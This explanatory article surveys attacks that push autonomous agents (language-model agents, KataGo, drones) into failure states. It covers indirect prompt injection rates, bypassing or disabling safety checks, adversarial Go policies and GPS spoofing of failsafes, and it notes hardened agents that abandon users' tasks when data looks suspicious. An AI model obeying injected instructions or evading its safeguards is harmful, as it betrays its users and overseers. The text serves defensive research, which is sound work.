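# How attackers push autonomous agents into abnormal operating states, and how to defend recovery mechanisms

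## Abnormal states, recovery mechanisms and who can trigger them

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Examples include drones, robotaxis, factory robots, programs that play Go and assistants that run on language models. All of them eventually run into problems, such as a failed sensor, a dropped radio link or a web page that does not load. Designers therefore give agents ways to cope, such as stopping, trying again, switching to a backup or calling a person.

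Recovery mechanisms work well enough against accidents, but attackers can exploit them because they can often fake or cause whatever the agent treats as a sign of trouble. Someone who can cut a drone's radio link, or make a software agent's tool look broken, can choose when the agent leaves normal operation and partly influence what it does next.

An *abnormal operating state* is any condition outside an agent's normal operation. A *recovery mechanism* is anything designers build in to keep the agent safe or working when something goes wrong. How easily an attacker can reach one depends a good deal on where it sits in the agent's working cycle.

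### The agent loop

An agent observes its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and judges whether the job is done. If not, it repeats the cycle. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes a version of this cycle for networks of machines such as drone swarms, in which each machine senses its environment, shares its observations, analyses the combined data and reconfigures itself.

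In a *language-model agent*, a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, such as a web search or a database query, and reads the result. This result, including any error message, is called the *tool response*. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Agentic AI* that the agent takes each tool response into its next round of reasoning.

Suppose a company asks such an agent to copy a supplier's new prices into its own catalogue. The agent opens the supplier's page, finds the prices that differ, calls a database tool to change them, and then checks whether any differences remain. Recovery mechanisms operate throughout this process. There may be a *safety check* (often called a guardrail), a separate rule, classifier or model that approves or blocks an action before it happens. If the database tool returns an error, the agent tries again, and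 after a few failures it may switch tools or ask an employee. A limit on steps or spending ends the run if the agent never concludes that it has finished. In a drone, more of the recovery mechanisms operate at the observing stage, where a fault detector monitors the sensors and the radio link and can take control away from the mission software.

Each recovery mechanism has a trigger condition and a response. An attacker can trigger the mechanism when nothing is wrong, keep it from triggering when something is, or exploit what the response does. The agent's judgment of its own progress is also vulnerable, because it relies on observations that the attacker may have shaped.

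### States and mechanisms

The states in the table overlap. A machine that is restarting after a fault, for instance, is often degraded as well.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Halted (state) | The agent has stopped and waits for something to restart it | A lift stuck between floors |
| Looping (state) | The agent keeps working without getting nearer the end | A printer that feeds and rejects the same sheet over and over |
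| Degraded (state) | The agent works with less ability or less protection than usual | A phone in low-power mode |
| Recovering (state) | The agent is restarting, repairing or re-checking itself after a fault | A laptop that scans its disk after a crash |
| Unfamiliar situation (state) | The agent faces conditions unlike its training | A driver from a hot country who meets ice |
| Retry (mechanism) | The agent repeats the failed action | Redialling after a dropped call |
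| Fallback (mechanism) | A substitute takes over | A shop that takes cash when the card reader is down |
| Emergency stop (mechanism) | A person or sensor cuts the motion at once | The red button on an escalator |
| Call for human help (mechanism) | The agent hands the decision to a person | A self-checkout till that summons an attendant |
| Failsafe (mechanism) | The system moves to a state that its designers presume safe, such as landing or stopping | A gas hob that shuts its valve when the flame goes out |

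The last row uses the word "presume" because stopping is not always safe. A hob can safely be switched off, but whether a vehicle can safely stop depends on where it is, and an attacker may have chosen that location.

Designers must also decide what happens when a safety check crashes, times out or loses its connection and so gives no answer. A *fail-open* check lets the action proceed, the way an electric lock on an office door releases during a power cut. A *fail-closed* check blocks the action, the way a bank declines a card payment when its fraud system is unreachable. An attacker can disable a fail-open check to get an unchecked action through, or a fail-closed check to stop the agent's work.

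### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about the attacker. For attacks on recovery mechanisms, these assumptions cover what the attacker controls, knows and wants.

An attacker may control only the agent's direct inputs, such as the moves an opponent plays or the text a user types. Other attackers may be able to change the agent's environment, which for software consists of web pages, emails and files. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (Behzadan, 2017), a survey of weak points in drone networks, mentions blinding a drone's camera with a laser and changing the texture of the ground beneath it so that it misjudges its own movement. An attacker may also control the responses of a tool the agent uses. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues describe an email tool for agents called postmark-mcp, which behaved correctly for fifteen releases before its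 supplier added a single line of code that silently copied every outgoing email to an attacker.

Lotfi, Karim and colleagues argue that language-model agents lack any reliable separation between data and instructions, so text that an agent fetched as information can redirect its behaviour as if the user had written it. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page or a tool response. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls, and found that the position of the hidden text in the sequence of calls mattered most. Cleaning only the first tool response would have caught 67% of the successful injections. A cap on turns, the obvious guard against looping, made no difference, as attacks succeeded about equally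 often at three, five and seven turns.

An attacker does not need to be present when an agent encounters the attack. According to *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents in working software environments, one poisoned page or document can affect every agent that later reads it. A false entry in an agent's long-term memory can extend the effect to every later session that retrieves it.

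Many of these openings exist because the agent has no *provenance*, or verifiable record of origin, for the signals and text it perceives. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such case in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a user's click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but the security firm Manifold Security found that it never checked whether the click was real, so another browser extension could forge it.

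Attackers' knowledge of the target varies just as widely. Some have its code, some can only send it inputs and watch how it responds, and some know little beyond the type of system. Behzadan and Munir separate active attacks from passive ones, which feed nothing into the system and only reveal how it is built and how it behaves, for example by analysing its network traffic. Attackers who don't know the exact target may still succeed, because attacks can carry over from one system to another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 44–81% of the attacks that worked on the most robust models in the study transferred when reused. Attacks from the weaker models seldom worked on the stronger ones.

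An attacker's simplest aim is to stop the agent. A *denial of service* attack stops or slows a system without needing to take it over, like a prankster who keeps a restaurant's only phone line busy.

A second aim is to run up costs. The usual measure is *step amplification*, the number of steps an agent takes under attack divided by the number it takes normally. For example, an agent that normally takes 10 steps to do a task but takes 60 under attack has an amplification of 6. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues call it "denial-of-wallet" when groups of agents fall into feedback loops and exhaust a shared budget.

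The attacker may also want the agent to keep acting without its protection, in which case an operator would see an agent that still works. Many products use a router to pick which model handles each request. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues note that crafted inputs can make the router send requests to cheaper models with weaker safety training.

Stopping an agent or wasting its money may involve no forbidden action, so both are hard to catch with checks that look at one action at a time. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues give an example without an attacker. An agent that allocates capacity on a 5G phone network could take a little capacity away from the emergency services at each step. Every reallocation passes its local check, but the network still misses the deadline for restoring that service. A person watching might notice, but Lotfi and colleagues also observe that one agent may issue thousands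 of tool calls while its human operator reviews a handful of decisions.

### Exposure to indirect prompt injection in late 2026

Published success rates for indirect prompt injection in 2026 ranged from zero to above 40%. Most of the variation comes from differences in the model, the safeguards around it and how hard the attackers tried.

The high figures come from *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an October benchmark that planted hostile text in files, file names, archives and program output while agents with full command-line access worked through 40 long tasks. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% for individual models. The average probably overstates the exposure of a good agent at the end of 2026, because the models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and several small open models as well as newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude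 Sonnet 4.6. On a subset of cases chosen because attacks often worked there, outside classifiers added as a defence still let through about 44% of attacks. Stricter wording in the agent's own instructions cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models then completed fewer of their tasks.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the whole conversation, which helped them, but an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it.

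Newer models did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios against Anthropic's browser agent running on Claude Opus 5. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as the company's most robust yet on a similar external benchmark.

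Much of this protection was outside the model, though. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that attackers hijacked the Opus 4.8 browser agent in 31.5% of attempts with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. Anyone who could disable or bypass those safeguards would have found the agent much easier to hijack.

The problem persisted elsewhere too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks well when they came through the chat window, but less well when they came through tools and outside content. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, and its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, lists successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI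 Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites where criminals had hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Zorz (2026) writes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents hardened by standard methods can learn to quit whenever the data looks suspicious, which ends both the attack and the user's task. This defeats an attacker who wants to steal something, but one who only wants to stop the agent needs nothing more than suspicious-looking text.

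### Why protection against accidents can fail against attackers

Engineers have good methods for dealing with accidental failures. They estimate how often each part will fail, add spares, and test the system by deliberately making parts fail, which is called *fault injection*. But the estimates assume that failures happen by chance, so they don't apply to failures an attacker causes on purpose.

Suppose a machine shuts down completely only when two alarms fire in the same hour. Each alarm fires falsely once in 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. If the two are independent, the probability that both fire falsely in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The machine would shut down falsely about once in 114 years of continuous running, which most engineers would consider good enough.

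Careful engineers already doubt that two alarms are fully independent. If one false alarm in ten comes from a cause that both alarms share, such as a dip in the supply voltage, false shutdowns happen about every 10,000 hours, or 14 months. That is a hundred times as often as with independent alarms, but it is still a rate that engineers can plan around.

If both alarms depend on one channel, such as the same radio signal, an attacker who can transmit on it can set off both at will. The one-in-a-million figure was correct for accidents, but it doesn't apply here because the risk now depends on how hard the channel is to reach. Separate channels would still help, because the attacker would then need access to both.

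An attacker can also time a fault for the worst moment, whereas accidental faults happen at random moments, most of them harmless. Designers often have the system wait for a fault to clear, because many accidental faults clear on their own, but an attacker can keep a fault going for as long as it helps the attack.

Behzadan and Munir noticed the same gap in resilience research, most of which dealt with natural and random disturbances. They object to a common definition of resilience, the ability to endure failure and recover, because recovery can come too late. A cloud service that leaks confidential data may be running again within minutes, but the data remains exposed. They instead measure resilience by the minimum cost to an attacker of forcing the system into an undesired state. By that measure, the two alarms on a shared channel provide little more resilience than one.

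They also put the attack itself into mathematical form. Let *x* be the state of the system and *β* the state of its environment, and let the rule *f* determine how the system changes over time:

*dx/dt = f(x, β)*

An attacker can alter *x* directly by tampering with the system, or alter *β* and let the system's own rule, *f*, carry it to the undesired state. Triggering a recovery mechanism from outside is an attack of the second kind, because the attacker doesn't break into the system and *f* works as designed. Behzadan and Munir add that the effect lasts longest if the attacker gets the system into a *basin of attraction*, a set of states from which it moves towards the undesired state without further interference. A robot that stays halted until a technician resets it would be a simple case, since a single false alarm is enough to keep it halted.

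Behzadan had an early and very plain statement of the problem. His 2017 survey lists the usual responses to faults in drones: hover when the fault is temporary, return to base when it persists, and self-destruct when it is fatal, as after a crash or capture. Because software may set these off automatically, he called fault handling "yet another attack surface". If a drone hovers whenever it briefly loses its radio link, an adversary can jam the link and hold the drone in place, where it is easier to shoot down or seize. Hovering makes sense if the link will soon return, and here the adversary decides whether it does. He considered the self-destruct mechanism more serious. Someone who can feed a military drone false sensor readings that look like capture could have it destroy itself. (What drones do in practice when they lose a signal varies by model and setting.)

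Behzadan's survey gives a subtler example, taken from earlier work on collision avoidance. Two aircraft are on course to collide, so the warning system tells one to descend and the other to climb. Lower down, a second pair gets the same advice. The descending aircraft from the first pair is now on course to hit the climbing aircraft from the second, and the system's new warning comes too late to follow, even though no component has failed. Behzadan argued that someone able to falsify the traffic data could cause such a conflict on purpose.

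Behzadan also saw a difficulty for defenders. A drone that detects an attack on its navigation commonly responds by hovering or returning to base, and an attacker might want to trigger those same responses. He did not test any of this in flight. His table of attacks that researchers had yet to investigate has one entry for fault handling, "Manipulation of fault detection".

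## Go programs led into positions they misjudge

Most of the attacks Behzadan proposed depend on interference or a false signal, such as a jammed link or a forged sensor reading. But an attacker can also make an agent fail when everything it perceives is true. The clearest measurements of this come from the board game Go, where researchers trained an opponent that beats a superhuman program using only legal moves. The opponent is a poor Go player, but it wins by steering the game into positions that the program misjudges.

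Researchers call such an opponent an *adversarial policy*. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action, and an adversarial policy is trained to make another particular agent, the victim, perform badly.

### Simulated sports

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, demonstrated the effect in games between simulated robots. The victims had learned by *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing current or earlier versions of itself. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position and won 86% of the time, because the runner fell over without being touched.

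The attacker could watch the victim's actions but had no view of its internal workings. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores, and less than 3% of the practice that the victim had received. It was this cheap partly because the victim never changed. Let *T* be the rule that gives the next state of the game from the current state *s*, the attacker's action *a* and the victim's action *v*. If *v* always comes from the same fixed policy, the attacker faces a simpler rule:

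*T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v)*

Because the victim is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and learn by ordinary trial and error what beats it. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

To find out how the adversarial blocker won, the researchers masked the runner's view, replacing the opponent's real position with a constant value. The masked runner beat the same adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Masking would have a serious drawback as a defence, though, because the masked runner lost to the ordinary blocker 78% of the time, compared with 47% without the mask.

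Opponents that merely behaved strangely, by moving at random or lying limp, won this game less than 1% of the time, although they did much better in a penalty shoot-out. The attack was also weaker in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

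Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had. But it had to win differently, by physically tripping the runner, and the researchers took this as a sign that more retraining might help.

### The attack on KataGo

Those robots were not especially good at their sports. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, to test whether only weak agents have this problem.

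Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging which groups will survive. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it *searches* through possible continuations before it moves. Its search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

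The attackers were academic researchers who could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but could not use its internal weights. They call this *gray-box access*, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much. The researchers' adversary program started from random play, practised against early versions of KataGo, and moved on to stronger versions as it improved.

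The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. When Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched program, it exploited a different weakness.

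The second adversary beat the original KataGo in all 1,000 games without search and in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. In samples of 50 games, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. Search is the closest thing KataGo has to a recovery mechanism, because it can catch a mistake before the program acts on it. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but at ten million visits a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

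Training the second adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary still loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. This is the main evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw rather than by being a better player.

### What KataGo gets wrong

The adversary leads KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the group. KataGo's network doesn't detect that the ring is in danger. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the loss only one move before the capture.

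KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on the problem. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network sees too few to learn how they behave, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well. Ring positions also vary enormously. An adversary needs to find only one kind that works and then has little reason to look for others, so fixing that kind may leave many others unfixed.

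People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, on the project's website, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server, and 6 wins in 9 against another program, Leela Zero, at 4,096 visits. Pelrine even won after giving the KataGo bot a head start of nine handicap stones. By contrast, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match against KataGo in which the world's strongest professional received two stones and extra time to make the contest roughly even.

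The trained adversary transferred poorly to other Go programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players who understood its strategy could adapt it, and Wang and colleagues report that others have since used it against several leading programs.

### Three defences and their new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win one game in 50 against the retrained program, even when the program was limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the program at 4,096 visits.

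Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more months of training, along with two others. The second defence was nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo against it. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings.

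One of their measures of robustness is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. This is close to Behzadan and Munir's definition of resilience as the minimum cost to an attacker. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so an experiment can show that a program can be beaten with little computing power but can't prove that beating it requires a lot. The table gives their results for new adversaries, with the computing power used to train each one shown as a share of that used for the defended program.

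| Defence | New adversary | Visits by defender | Adversary wins | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Final-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
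| Same | Final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, leads KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating the board position forbids the recapture. According to KataGo's developer, that rule almost never matters, and the network's predictions in these positions are the same whichever version of the rule is in force. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring mistake.

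Nine rounds of retraining worked well against the adversaries KataGo had already faced and gave some protection against new ones. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the final-round adversary still won often at high visit counts, and retraining weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the retrained one in 66% of games. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

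The 467% for the vision transformer is high mostly because Tseng and colleagues trained that program so briefly, so it is not good evidence that the defence worked. The figure includes all the earlier training of the original adversary, and the additional training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself. Even the original adversary, with no training against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore these positions.

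They also applied a human standard, under which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could step in at the critical moment and avoid the losing mistake. An amateur almost always could, so every defended program failed.

### Results since 2024

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may resist the attack better than a network of either type alone. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they did not train a new adversary against their network, and KataGo's earlier patches had also looked effective until new adversaries were trained against them.

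Tseng and colleagues suggested another approach, training an agent against a varied pool of opponents instead of near-copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared methods of this kind in a two-player game. The methods generally produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but every agent eventually lost more than half its games to an opponent trained to beat it.

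Go researchers still treat the problem as open. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of programs trained this way. Defenders can stop a known attack with little effort and make the next one take more effort, but none of these later studies shows a Go program withstanding a newly trained adversary.

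### Agents outside games

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that most real attackers lack: a copy of the victim, as many practice games as they had the computing power to run, and an unambiguous signal of success. Someone attacking a company's warehouse robot may get only a few attempts before the staff notice, and the company can change the robot between attempts.

Attackers don't have to practice on the target, though. They can train against a public model and try the result on a private one, or learn from published examples, as Pelrine did. They can also search for weaknesses using less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which finds situations a game-playing agent handles badly without training an adversary. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a simple chess opponent that picks whichever legal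 move makes the model most likely to reply with an illegal one. Developers can use the same methods to test their own agents before attackers do.

It is unclear whether Go makes the problem look better or worse than it is elsewhere. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs should be easy to defend, because the attacker can only make legal moves and the programs play far better than people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

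A Go program also has to keep playing, whereas many other agents can stop or call a person when they are unsure, though attackers can exploit that too. But KataGo was confident in the positions it misjudged, so if it had asked for help whenever its estimated chance of winning dropped, it would usually have asked too late. A separate monitor that looks for unusual activity inside the network might do better. Gleave and colleagues found that their adversaries produced very unusual activity in the victims' networks, but some ordinary opponents in humanoid sumo did too, so such a monitor could raise many false alarms.

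Language-model agents show a similar pattern. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against indirect prompt injection, keeps rewriting its attacks until they get past the defence in place, so it would adapt to a retrained detector of malicious text too. The defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the inputs to each tool call may come from. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing early also limited actions, and it defeated the passing attack completely. Such a rule is easy to write for passing but much harder for judging whether a group of stones will survive.

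## Drones and robotaxis that land or stop when unsure

A drone or driverless car can abandon its task when its sensors or radio links fail. The drone hovers, lands or flies home, and the car pulls over or stops in its lane. These responses are public knowledge, so an attacker who can cause or fake such a failure knows roughly what the machine will do next.

### What a drone does when it loses a signal

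A small drone usually depends on a radio link to its pilot and on signals from navigation satellites, such as GPS, which it uses to find its position. If it loses only the pilot link, it can still navigate. Losing the satellite signals during an automatic flight is worse, because the motion sensors in consumer drones are too imprecise to keep the drone on its route by themselves.

According to the manufacturer DJI, its drones fly home, hover or land when they lose the controller's signal for a few seconds, depending on the owner's settings. Hovering gives the link time to come back but drains the battery. Flying home requires a known position and a clear path, so the drone first climbs to a preset height. Landing requires neither, but the drone comes down on whatever is below it, which may be a lake or a road.

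Autopilot software often combines these responses. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes a drone that by default holds its position briefly so the pilot can notice the problem and take over, then carries out the response the owner chose. If the drone loses its position during an automatic flight, it tries to return home. If it can't, it lands, and if it has no position estimate at all, it simply descends. When several failsafes trigger together, the drone carries out the most severe response.

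Manufacturers can hardly keep a drone's emergency behaviour secret, because pilots need to know it and anyone can buy the same model and watch it. Owners can change the settings, which makes a particular drone harder to predict, but an outsider who recognises the model can start from the defaults. Behzadan warned in 2017 that such fault handling gives attackers another way in. In 2019, a team in South Korea measured how far attackers could exploit it.

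### False satellite signals

*GPS spoofing* means broadcasting false satellite signals that a receiver accepts as real. Civilian GPS signals, unlike military ones, are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so a consumer drone cannot tell from the signals alone whether they came from a real satellite.

In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) studied whether defenders could use spoofing, or false signals, to lead an intruding drone away. Airports and military bases already had jammers that made such drones hover or land, but this left a drone that might carry explosives inside the protected area. The researchers assumed a well-equipped defender who could locate the drone, identify its model and jam its remote control, and who had studied that model beforehand. They had government approval for the experiments.

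The manuals for three of the four drones explained what happened when the radio link failed but did not mention GPS failure, so the researchers disrupted the GPS signal to see how the drones would respond. All four stopped using GPS and held their position or height with other sensors, but they responded differently once a signal came back.

| Drone | When a satellite signal returns | Position of whoever controls a false signal |
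|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard and Phantom 4 | Hovers, using GPS again | Can move the drone after it leaves the failsafe |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Resumes its planned route | Can divert the drone after it leaves the failsafe |
| 3DR Solo | Stays in the failsafe until the pilot gives a command | Has no influence once the failsafe is on |

The DJI and Parrot drones were vulnerable because they recovered automatically after losing GPS. Drones often lose GPS among tall buildings, where the next signal they receive is nearly always real. Noh and colleagues write that this recovery procedure "was designed without considering GPS spoofing". A hovering drone constantly corrects for wind, so when a false signal makes it appear to drift, the correction moves the drone.

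The Phantom 4 was harder to mislead because it also used GLONASS, the Russian satellite system. A false GPS signal alone left it in its failsafe, so the researchers had to interfere with GLONASS as well. Separate channels make such attacks harder, though here the second was open to the same kind of interference as the first.

With the 3DR Solo, an attacker would have to keep the failsafe from triggering. This was possible because the Solo tolerated brief disagreements between its GPS and motion sensors, so that ordinary glitches would not end every flight. Noh and colleagues demonstrated this only in simulation but tested the other drones in the field. All four drones moved in the direction the researchers chose, with errors of less than 3 degrees for the Phantom 4, 9 for the Solo, 10 for the Bebop and 20 for the Phantom 3.

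Taking full control of a drone with false GPS signals is much harder than triggering its failsafe, so these results do not mean that anyone with a transmitter can steal one. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues investigate what full control requires, and treat avoiding a crash as a challenge in itself. Triggering the failsafe is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the drone.

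The Solo's rule of waiting for the pilot gave the best protection against being steered, but an attacker who also jams the remote control can stop the pilot from giving the command that would end the failsafe. The drone then stays where it is until its battery runs low or the jamming stops.

### Checking the sensors against the drone's motion

A drone can check its GPS signal against its other sensors. If GPS shows a sudden jump of 50 metres but the accelerometers recorded no matching acceleration, the GPS reading is probably wrong. *EKF Failsafe*, part of the documentation for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describes such a check. The Solo ran a version of ArduPilot.

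In simplified form, let *g* be the speed according to GPS and *m* the speed predicted from the motion sensors. Let *σ* be the size of disagreement that ordinary noise would produce. The software calculates

*r = |g − m| / σ*

and triggers the failsafe if *r* stays too high for too long. Suppose *σ* is 2 metres per second and the motion sensors predict 5. A GPS speed of 6 gives an *r* of 0.5, which is unremarkable, but a GPS speed of 15 gives an *r* of 5.

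It is difficult to choose how much disagreement to allow. ArduPilot warns that a sensitive setting can make the drone land during an aggressive manoeuvre, while a tolerant one lets it fly further off course before it reacts. Its documentation includes the log of a real flight in which outside interference, probably from a powerful radio tower, corrupted the GPS readings and the drone switched to landing. The check worked as intended, but the incident shows that interference can force a landing, whether it is deliberate or accidental.

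An attacker can therefore benefit from either setting, since a sensitive check is easier to trigger and a tolerant one is easier to evade. Better sensors would ease the trade-off by reducing *σ*, but they are heavier and more expensive.

Noh and colleagues considered other defences for legitimate drones and found problems with most. Filtering out the false signal fails when the signal is strong enough, and blocking it with several antennas takes more space than a small drone has. They favoured a traffic-management system in which drones register their routes in advance. Ground stations would watch for false signals and for drones that leave their routes, and could take control of a drone in trouble. They did not build or test such a system, and anyone who broke into it could gain access to many drones.

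### Recovery that still obeys the rules of the flight

Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) argue in *SpecGuard* that landing is a poor default response when a drone detects an attack, because the drone may come down somewhere dangerous or in the attacker's hands. They also criticise earlier recovery software for focusing only on preventing an immediate crash. In one of their simulations, an earlier method kept a drone in the air during an attack on its gyroscope, but at 15 metres, below the 25-metre minimum in its instructions. The drone could have crashed into an obstacle between those heights.

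SpecGuard is a controller that takes over during an attack and continues the flight within its rules. Dash and colleagues wrote 12 such rules in a formal language for conditions that change over time. The rule against collisions, for example, is

*G(d > 5)*

where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and *G* means that the condition must always hold. The controller learned by trial and error in simulation, where it received a score for how well it kept to each rule. Above 5 metres the score for this rule is 1. Below that distance it is

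*ρ = 2 / (1 + e^(−k(d − 5))) − 1*

where *k* sets how steeply the score falls. With *k* equal to 1, the score is −0.46 at 4 metres and −0.96 at 1 metre. The controller can therefore learn that it is getting closer to an obstacle before it hits one. It maximises the sum of the scores, so it will give up some score on one rule, such as keeping close to its route, to avoid breaking another. When the researchers used a simple pass-or-fail score instead, the trained controller broke about 25% of the rules even without an attack. With the graded score it broke none.

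SpecGuard's other main component discards the corrupted sensor's readings and estimates the missing values from the last trustworthy data and a model of how the vehicle moves. Dash and colleagues then trained the controller against a simulated attacker that learned alongside it, much as the Go researchers retrained KataGo against its adversaries.

The table compares SpecGuard with five earlier methods. "Overt" attacks add large errors to a sensor's readings at once, while "stealthy" attacks add small errors that build up. The middle column gives the share of expected rule violations that the attacks actually caused. A recovery counts as successful if the vehicle gets within 5 metres of its final destination without crashing or stalling.

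| Test | Rule violations | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, overt attacks (simulated) | 67–79% | 38–46% |
| SpecGuard, overt attacks (simulated) | 13.5% | 92.1% |
| Earlier methods, stealthy attacks (simulated) | 70–90% | 17–43% |
| SpecGuard, stealthy attacks (simulated) | 14.8% | 90.4% |
| SpecGuard, real drone | 10% | 90% |
| SpecGuard, real ground rover | 5% | 100% |

SpecGuard's failures were also milder. When an earlier method failed to recover a vehicle, the vehicle collided with something at least 81% of the time. SpecGuard had no collisions in this comparison, and its failed flights ended too far from their destination. SpecGuard used about 15% more processor time on the real drone.

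Perhaps the most useful result for this subject is that SpecGuard broke no rules in 500 simulated flights without an attack. It normally activates only when a detector raises an alarm, so the researchers set off false alarms on purpose to test it. An attacker who triggered SpecGuard falsely would gain much less than one who triggered a landing, because the drone would carry on with its job.

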